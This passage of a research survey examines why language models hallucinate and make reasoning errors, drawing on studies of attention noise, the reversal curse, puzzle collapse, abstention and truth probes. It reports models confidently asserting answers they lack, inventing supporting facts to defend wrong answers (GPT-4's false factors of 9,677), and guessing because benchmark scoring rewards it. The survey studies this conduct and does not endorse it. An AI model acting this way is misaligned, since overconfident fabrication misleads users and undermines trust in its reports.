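This limit is real, but it explains few actual hallucinations. It holds for a single layer, while chat models have many, and it applies only to long lists. In an appendix, Peng and colleagues show GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard failing on tiny problems in early 2024. In one, Alice is the younger sister of Bob, Bob is the elder brother of Tim, and the models have to determine whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three answered yes, although the prompt doesn't give enough information to tell. A problem with three people is far too small for the theorem to apply, so these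 mistakes need another explanation.

The limit also applies to looking up a single fact. Peng and colleagues note that the proof barely uses Grace's list. The same argument applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and then asks where Einstein was born, if the model has to answer immediately. The proof limits how much of a long prompt one layer can make available at one position. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to single-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers that processes text without standard attention.

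A chain of thought makes the Chopin question much easier, because once the model has written "Nicolas Chopin", it needs only one more lookup. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, but prove that when a single layer has to apply a lookup many times in a row, the minimum number of written steps grows with the square root of the list's length. A list four times as long therefore requires at least about twice as many steps.

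Another of their theorems covers models with many layers. If a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is true, no transformer of fixed size can reliably solve large cases of certain problems in one pass. One such problem is deciding whether a chain of permitted moves leads from one point to another. The theorem does not establish how large the cases must be before models fail. Raju and Netrapalli reply that writing out intermediate steps provably allows transformers to compute more. Their multiply-and-add task is a composition of functions, and accuracy on it declined smoothly with length, as the noise formula predicts. A strict limit on composition is therefore an unlikely cause of these errors, but it remains a plausible cause of errors when a model has to answer without writing out steps.

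### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can have trouble using a stored fact even when a question needs only that fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. It named a celebrity's mother 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity child of a given parent only 33 per cent of the time.

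The difference arises because text that gives the son's name first trains a model to predict the mother's name from the son's, but does little to make the son's name more likely after the mother's. Models can usually reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieving stored facts rather than in inference. This puts it between a logical error and an error of knowledge. If the model guesses a name anyway, the answer looks to the user like an ordinary hallucination.

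Song and colleagues still included the reversal curse in their 2026 survey of reasoning failures, and models are still normally pretrained in one direction, so the cause probably remains. But the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, which can search the web or think of likely candidates and check each one in the direction the model learned the fact.

### The dispute over a collapse of reasoning

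*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. The Apple team used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

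On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero as difficulty increased further. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. In failed attempts, they often settled on a wrong answer early and used the remaining tokens on it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and reported that giving them an explicit algorithm did not help.

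*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days and was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, makes three main objections. One is that some cases of the river-crossing puzzle had no solution. Under the rules, a boat that holds three people cannot carry six or more pairs across, but the automatic grader counted every answer to these cases as a failure. This objection is decisive for these cases, but they are only part of one puzzle.

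Lawsen also notes that long solutions may not fit in a model's output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that models abbreviate their answers well before the limit, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Abbreviating would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one.

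For his remaining objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. His budget was too small for many trials. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorised the program. The result shows that models can state the method, which is a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves without error.

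Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle tested only that second skill. They asked models for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised list would be useless. The prompt contained a rule that determines every move, so the models had nothing to plan. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, following the noise formula. According to its fitted curve, DeepSeek R1, which was tested in both studies, would complete 255 moves correctly only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

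This is the best available evidence that slips in executing a known method are enough to cause the collapse. Such slips also explain why giving the model an explicit algorithm did not help, since a model that already has the method gains little from being told it. But noise in attention does not explain why the chains of thought became shorter on the hardest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues may therefore have found two separate effects, a build-up of errors and a tendency to stop early.

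### Invented links in colouring puzzles

Noise and limits on composition explain how a model reaches a wrong result from correct information. A model can also reason correctly from information it has invented. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) found this in graph colouring, a puzzle in which points joined by a line must have different colours. The main set contained 500 puzzles with eight points and four colours. Each prompt listed all the lines and asked for a colouring, or the word "Impossible" if there was none.

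The researchers tested reasoning models from five companies on two versions of each puzzle, one about a mathematical graph and one about a group of friends who did not want to wear the same colour of shirt. Error rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 20 per cent of the solvable friends puzzles wrong, while o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, made no mistakes on the mathematical version. In almost every model, the most common error was to call a solvable puzzle impossible.

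The models' written reasoning sometimes included a link that was not in the prompt, such as a friendship between George and Heather. Each link is a restriction, so an extra one can make a solvable puzzle unsolvable. This may explain why the models wrongly called some puzzles impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg checked how many of these wrong answers would have been correct if the invented links had been real.

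| Model and reasoning setting | Puzzles | Share of false "impossible" answers that the invented links would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 8 points, friends | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 points, mathematical | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| o3-mini, high | 12 points, both versions | more than half |
| Grok 3 Mini, high | 12 points, friends | more than half |
| Grok 3 Mini, high | 12 points, mathematical | 9 of 24 (38%) |
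| Grok 3 Mini, low | 8 points, mathematical | 17 of 143 (12%) |

These are shares of one type of error, so they are not quite shares of all wrong answers. The share was also low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the main set. The researchers could not calculate it for o1-mini, or for o3-mini on its lower settings, because these models did not show enough of their reasoning.

A chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also tested the explanation without relying on chains of thought. In the mathematical version, the models most often invented a link between points 6 and 7, the two with the highest numbers. The researchers therefore made a set of solvable puzzles that would become impossible if this link were added. They compared these with solvable puzzles that had the same numbers of links and could also be made impossible by adding one link,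 though not necessarily the one between 6 and 7. Nearly all the models had higher error rates on the first set. This is strong evidence that the invented links cause wrong answers, at least in this kind of puzzle.

Under the narrow definition, an invented link is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. The hallucination causes the wrong conclusion, even though the inference from the link to the conclusion may be valid. A user who saw only the word "Impossible" would probably call it a logical error. Better rules of inference would not help the model, but making it check each link against the prompt might.

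It is unclear why models invent these links. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that a model may confuse the prompt with its own earlier reasoning, or may represent high-numbered points too similarly. Noise in attention could have a similar effect, since the prompt is a long list of nearly identical items. Grok 3 Mini on its high setting invented more links in the larger puzzles, which fits the noise explanation. But among puzzles with eight points, longer lists of links did not consistently lead to more invented links, and nobody has checked whether the noise formula predicts how many there are.

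### False claims in support of a wrong answer

A wrong conclusion can also lead to false statements of fact. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and then gave its factors as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 correctly answered no. When questioned this way, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 87 per cent.

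Much of this happened because the models output "yes" or "no" before doing the calculation, and the explanation then had to continue from that word. In text, a statement that a number is not prime is usually followed by its factors, so a made-up pair of factors is a more likely continuation than a retraction.

Asking the models to reason before they answered made them much more accurate. Reasoning models do this by default, so the results from 2023 do not show how often snowballing happens now. Shojaee and colleagues found early wrong answers in failed puzzle attempts, which suggests that a model can still commit to something false inside a long chain of thought.

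Snowballing and invented links both connect hallucinations with reasoning errors, but neither shows that the two have a common cause in the strict sense. In snowballing, a missing calculation leads to a false fact, while with invented links, a false fact leads to a wrong conclusion. Preventing the first error also prevents the errors that follow from it, but not errors of the same kind that arise in other ways. Making GPT-4 calculate first would have prevented it from inventing factors of 9,677, but not from inventing someone's birthday.

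### Could accumulated noise explain a false birthday?

A question about Kalai's birthday has a short prompt and takes one lookup, so noise has little opportunity to build up. The largest noise rate that Raju and Netrapalli fitted was 0.022, for Flash on multiplication. At that rate and a length of 1, their formula gives an error rate far below one in a billion, but DeepSeek-V3 got the birthday wrong in all three attempts.

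The formula was not meant for such questions, because it assumes that the real model differs only slightly from one that is always right, as a model that can add differs from a perfect adder. That assumption fails for a model whose training data never mentioned a person's birthday, because the model lacks the date and more precise attention would not supply it.

Noise could still produce a false birthday when the date is somewhere in a long prompt. If a user pastes in a register of a thousand people and asks about one of them, a model might copy the date from a neighbouring line. The answer would look just like DeepSeek-V3's invented dates, but it would have more in common with an error in long addition. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by varying the length of the register. Errors about listed people should become more common as the register grows, while errors about a person who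 appears in neither the register nor the training data should stay equally common.

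## Why models answer when they do not know

DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays for Kalai, although its instructions were to give a date only if it knew it. The model did not have the right date, and it answered anyway. Most of the causes in the previous sections, such as noisy attention or facts that appear only once in the training text, explain why a model does not have the right answer. Those causes could differ between false dates, miscounts and faulty inferences, and all three could still involve the same failure of answering anyway.

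The share of questions that get a false answer is the product of two quantities:

false answers = w · a

Here *w* is the share of questions on which the model's best answer is wrong, and *a* is the share of those questions that it answers instead of declining. If *w* is 40 per cent and *a* is 90 per cent, 36 per cent of the questions get a wrong answer. Halving either one reduces this to 18 per cent, but only lowering *w* gives the user more right answers.

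### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer factual questions by default. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit (a group of connected features) that leads it to say it does not know. Features that respond to familiar people and things inhibit this circuit, and the model then answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model can give a false answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. The familiar name still inhibits the circuit, so the model answers anyway.

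GPT-4o's answer to a question about Kalai's dissertation may be an example. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title, the model answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. The title is wrong and the year is off by one, so the model probably learned something about Kalai in training, but too little to answer the question. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has traced how GPT-4o produced the answer.

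Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar signal a few months earlier in open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vector into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction received a score:

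s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

To find directions that mark unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They kept the directions that scored well on all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "unknown" direction is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" direction is active on the real versions of these names.

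To check that the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the vectors of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost all of them. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Across the whole test, the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but altering the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction reduced them much more.

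These interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the model's own, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments also tested random directions for comparison, so the size of the added vectors alone does not explain the results. Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism, in which the "unknown" direction reduces later layers' attention to the name and so interferes with the step that retrieves facts about it.

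The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they revealed controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining alone therefore seems to produce a familiarity signal, which post-training then links to refusal. The link is imperfect, since Gemma still leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

The pathways that Lindsey and colleagues traced for addition do not use features for familiar names, so a fault in the name circuit could make a model give a false birthday without affecting its addition. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that the signal they found may be specific to recalling facts.

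The circuit for declining seems to respond to more than names. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research on the inside of its models, reports that in Haiku a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" affects a feature for unknown answers. Role-playing as a child also strengthens the "I don't know" signal, even when the model would normally give the right answer. Neither finding shows that the circuit responds when a model is about to miscount.

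### Wrong facts and wrong inferences

Declining to answer makes sense when the model lacks a fact, but it is a poor substitute for an answer when the model has the facts and combines them badly. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* gives an example in which Claude 3.5 was asked whether the television series Ben 10 aired between the first and the third year after 2000. The model correctly stated that the series ran from December 2005 to April 2008, but then concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003.

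To measure how common such errors are, the researchers generated 7,200 questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata and gave them to nine models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" and explain their reasoning. Depending on the model, between 24.7 per cent (GPT-4) and 59.8 per cent of responses were hallucinations by the paper's definition. The researchers counted "I don't know" as correct, so every hallucination came from a model that answered when it could have declined.

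A program then converted each explanation into a network, with people and things as points and the relations between them as links, and compared it with a network of the true facts. It recorded faulty inference if the links matched too poorly, and faulty knowledge if the points did. This comparison produced the split between faulty inference (half of the errors on average) and faulty knowledge (42 per cent). The two categories overlapped by 7.9 to 21.1 per cent, depending on the model.

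These figures are rough. The program counts errors with both faults separately, so the three shares should add up to 100 per cent. That leaves an average of about 8 per cent for errors with both faults, which is at the very bottom of the reported range. The method can also confuse the two kinds of error. For example, the false statement that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize contains the right points and a wrong link, so the program could record it as a faulty inference even if the model had stored a false fact.

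The split also depends on the questions. The researchers designed theirs to require reasoning, which raises the share of faulty inferences. Questions about strangers' birthdays would produce almost no faulty inferences. The experiment shows that models often answer wrongly for both reasons when they can answer "I don't know", but it doesn't show whether they were unsure in both cases.

### Why guessing pays

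Kalai and colleagues blame the second failure largely on how developers grade models. On tests where only right answers earn a point, if a model assigns its best answer a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and zero for declining. Every question has at least one right answer, so *p* is always above zero. Declining therefore never maximises the expected score, however low *p* is.

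Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40 and gets a quarter of them right, so it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the second model higher.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong. These nine include tests of mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH), reasoning (BBH and MuSR) and software repair (SWE-bench), so the incentive to guess extends beyond factual questions. WildBench, the exception, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because under right-or-wrong grading a guess still raises the expected score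 when the search finds nothing useful.

As a remedy, they propose to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but with that penalty guessing would already pay at a confidence just above two thirds.)

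| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Some human exams have used penalties like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because the right amount of caution depends on the use. If the target is hidden, the best-scoring model depends on the penalty, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models. If the target is stated, one model can adapt and score best under both high and low penalties. They also want these targets in the main benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

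The argument shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but only experiments on training can show whether grading made today's models guess.

### Problems with no right answer

Unanswerable problems are useful for such experiments because they isolate the second failure. If a question leaves out a necessary number, better arithmetic cannot help, and the model can avoid an error only by pointing out the gap or declining to answer.

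*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One gives the dose of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others have a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in standard problems. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and used another language model to judge whether each response counted as abstaining. Its judgements matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

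Larger models abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. When a problem lacked information, they often invented it and then solved the problem.

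A longer chain of thought did not make s1.1, one of the reasoning models, abstain more often. When the researchers raised its limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention rate stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it.

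These comparisons do not separate the effect of rewards from the rest of reasoning training. A better comparison uses Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, which used example responses and then preferences between responses, made abstention more common on most kinds of question. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, and abstention became less common, as expected from the incentive argument. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, before any such reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this happened because the example responses included too few such questions.

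### Rewarding "I don't know"

If models guess because of how they are rewarded, changing the reward should stop them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with four small open models. They started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a number. In a manual check of a sample, about 87 per cent of the changes worked as intended. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

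The researchers first trained the models with reinforcement learning on answerable problems only. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training.

They then replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable ones and repeated the training. A correct answer to an answerable problem earned 1 point, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and all other responses earned 0. The table shows the results of training without and with the unanswerable problems.

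| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Solved answerable school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model barely changed on mathematics, but it learned to decline about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions when these made up 30 per cent of its training problems.

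The factual questions matter most for the claim that the errors share a cause, because the added training problems were all mathematical. The models still became much more likely to decline factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Since one change to training affected answers in both subjects, the result is evidence, under the strict definition, that a lack of reward for declining is a common cause of unwarranted answers to mathematical and factual questions.

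However, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so they did not check how the models handled factual questions that have an answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100 per cent in the third column. Even if the models were more selective, a question about aliens is easier to recognise as unanswerable than one about Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that the model may lack.

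The reward also differs from the one that Kalai and colleagues propose in that it deducts no points for a wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability *u* to a problem being unanswerable and has a probability *q* of solving it if it is answerable. Its expected reward is (1 − u) · q points for answering and *u* points for declining. If *u* is 10 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent, declining earns more on average (0.1 points) than answering (0.045 points), even though the problem probably has an answer. This may be one reason the models lost 3 to 10 percentage points on a harder set of answerable competition problems. The set had only 40 problems, so the exact losses are uncertain.

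### What the incentive leaves unexplained

Rewards for right answers cannot be the only reason models guess. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70 per cent of the unanswerable word problems before Shi and colleagues began their training. Earlier post-training may have encouraged this, but pretraining may have too, because it trains a model to match text that mostly contains answers. The gaps in Tülu's example responses may be another cause.

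The incentive also does not explain why a model lacks the right answer. In the product at the start of this section, rewarding "I don't know" lowers *a* and leaves *w* about the same. The models that Shi and colleagues trained to decline did not get better at mathematics, and most got slightly worse.

A confidence target also prevents only errors that the model is unsure about. DeepSeek-V3's answers varied for both the birthday and the number of Ds, which suggests that it was unsure of both. A high penalty for wrong answers could have made it decline both questions. The car-wash question may be different, because if the link between short distances and walking is strong enough, a model could give "walk" a probability of 95 per cent and answer even with a target of 90 per cent.

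Researchers could check this by asking each question many times, first with ordinary instructions and then with a target of 0.9. If the target stopped the false birthdays and miscounts but not the advice to walk, guessing under uncertainty would be a shared cause of only the first two errors.

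## Whether one internal signal marks all three kinds of error

If errors leave the same trace in a model's activations on every task, a probe that detects false facts should also detect wrong sums and faulty inferences. Several groups have tested this since 2024. Most found that a probe works well on one kind of task and poorly on others, but two studies from 2026 found that probes transferred better between tasks.

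### How the test works

Researchers ask a model many questions of one type, label each answer as right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the label from the model's activations. They then apply the same probe, unchanged, to another type of question. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where *h* is the model's internal vector at some point in the answer, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors. The further an answer's vector lies along that direction, the more likely the answer is to be right, according to the probe.

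The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Even if a probe trained on one kind of error detected the others, that would not prove that the errors share a cause. The probe may be detecting an effect that several causes produce, as a thermometer detects the fever caused by both flu and malaria. It may also be detecting something superficial, such as the length of the answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) reports that always picking the shortest answer on offer is right 88.8 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9 per cent on HaluEval, two popular sets of factual questions.

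Poor transfer does not rule out a common cause either, because the probe may have learned a shortcut that works only on its training task. Transfer also depends on the detector's design. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes two detectors of reasoning errors that researchers moved from one language model to another. One kept an AUC above 0.9, while the other's fell to between 0.33 and 0.59. Some common causes may also produce no shared internal signal. For example, rewarding guesses could lead a model to answer factual and mathematical questions through different internal mechanisms.

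### Strong detection within one skill

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest early test. It used two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ten datasets that included trivia, film roles, school mathematics, film reviews and language inference. Language inference is the closest of the ten to a test of logic, because the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

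Their probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares these probes with a simpler detector that uses only the lowest output score the model gave to any token in its answer. All figures are AUCs for the chat versions of the models, with a separate probe for each dataset.

| Task | Mistral, probe | Mistral, output scores | Llama, probe | Llama, output scores |
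|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Film roles | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Language inference | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

When the researchers moved probes between datasets, most AUCs were above 0.5. This is weak evidence of a general signal, because they counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that point the opposite way on another task, so no result could fall below 0.5. The comparison with output scores is more informative, and the transferred probes rarely did better than those scores. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and film roles. Probes also transferred to some extent from trivia to mathematics, for unexplained reasons, but not equally well in reverse.

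Orgad and colleagues call every error a hallucination, including biases and failures of common sense. Even with this broad definition, they conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

The output scores in the table suggest a different grouping of the errors. They detect many false facts and wrong calculations but are nearly useless for detecting errors in language inference and pronouns. A model therefore seems to be unsure often when it gets a fact or calculation wrong, but much less often when it makes an inference or pronoun error. This fits the earlier suggestion that a confidence target might stop false birthdays and miscounts but not the advice to walk to the car wash. However, the models are small and from 2023 and 2024, and the output scores of Mistral and Llama differ a lot even on mathematics.

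The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each of many questions. When they asked Mistral which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. For a problem about the cost of pencils, 29 answers were $16 and one was the correct $80. For questions like these, where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, they used the probe to choose among the 30 samples. Accuracy rose from 11 per cent with greedy decoding to 53 per cent with the probe on trivia, and from 10 to 82 per cent on mathematics.

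In both subjects, a model's activations can favour a right answer that the model seldom outputs, much as models that miscount a list can still encode the true count. Orgad and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a tendency to produce likely text may override signals of truthfulness. The probe cannot pick out the right answer if it never appears in the samples, as would probably happen with an obscure person's birthday.

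### Are the directions really separate?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets with three small models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the probes' directions. Probes trained on one set of factual questions also worked on others, but probes trained on biology or arithmetic word problems worked poorly on other subjects. The cosine between two probe directions was above 0.7 for one pair of factual datasets and below 0.5 for most other pairs.

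"Orthogonal" means at a right angle, and a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine just below 0.5 would be evidence of considerable overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) gives stronger evidence of separation. It compared probe directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most cosines were below 0.17 and none was above 0.31.

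Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on six of their datasets and tested it on the seventh, to see whether more varied training would reveal a general signal. This probe still did substantially worse than one trained on the seventh dataset. Combining the six datasets' directions in the best proportions did not close the gap, and neither did using a nonlinear probe.

Ordinary probes misclassified an average of 34 per cent of wrong answers as right on datasets missing from their training, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious threshold reduced the average to 9 per cent, but the probes then identified only 24 per cent of the right answers.

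Error probes also seem to transfer poorly between subjects when models write out their reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect failed chains of thought. In one example from Qwen2.5 3B, the model rated its confidence in two mathematics answers at 5 out of 5, but the probe estimated the risk of error at 0.004 for the correct answer and 0.932 for the wrong one. On school science questions, probes trained on mathematics had AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on science questions. Even the science probes were weak, so there was little signal to transfer.

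Few tests include models with long chains of thought. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on, but only on multi-step mathematics. The researchers also inserted the errors, for example by adding 1 to a correct result, and a model may process an inserted error differently from its own.

### Arithmetic probes that carry over to word problems

Transfer can be very good when the calculation stays the same. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and examined its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They focused on the first digit of the answer, where the model made most of its errors.

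The model represents digits roughly in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. One type of probe therefore projects the model's vector onto a plane and converts its angle θ into a digit:

digit = 10 · θ / 360°

An angle of 216 degrees, for example, gives a 6. The researchers trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to output and another to predict the correct digit. If the two predictions differ, the detector reports an error. Most versions of the detector were right more than 90 per cent of the time on a test set where half of the model's answers were wrong.

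A probe might predict the correct sum by adding the numbers itself. To check, Sun and colleagues looked for the two numbers being added and could recover their digits from an early layer with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes could predict the correct sum reliably only in much later layers, so they were probably using something the model had computed in between. The researchers describe this as partial, noisy information about the answer, which the model may fail to use fully.

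They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to addition steps in the model's written solutions to word problems. Accuracy was still about 85 per cent, nearly as high as for detectors trained on the word problems. This is firm evidence that addition errors share an internal signal whether the sum appears alone or within a word problem. But the model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, which made the task almost the same as the original one. The experiment did not test whether the signal also marks bad inferences or false factual claims.

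Detecting errors did little to help the model correct them. One detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to try again, the model corrected about 12 per cent of the wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

### The case for a general truth direction

Other researchers have argued that one direction separates true statements from false ones across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence for such a direction in 2023, though Azizian and colleagues note that its performance on new datasets was still limited. Later work found that probes trained on ordinary statements can fail on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained some of these failures in 2024 by showing that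 models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one.

Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific directions exist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This result is relevant to the one-cause explanation because the probes transferred between logic and facts.

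They also explain why directions can look separate when they do almost the same job. A model's vectors vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in others, and a difference between two probes in a dimension that hardly varies has little effect on their scores. Their version of the cosine takes this into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here *a* and *b* are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the new measure is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. Across their datasets, this measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The low cosines in the earlier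 studies are therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than they seem, but this does not affect the poor transfer that Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues measured.
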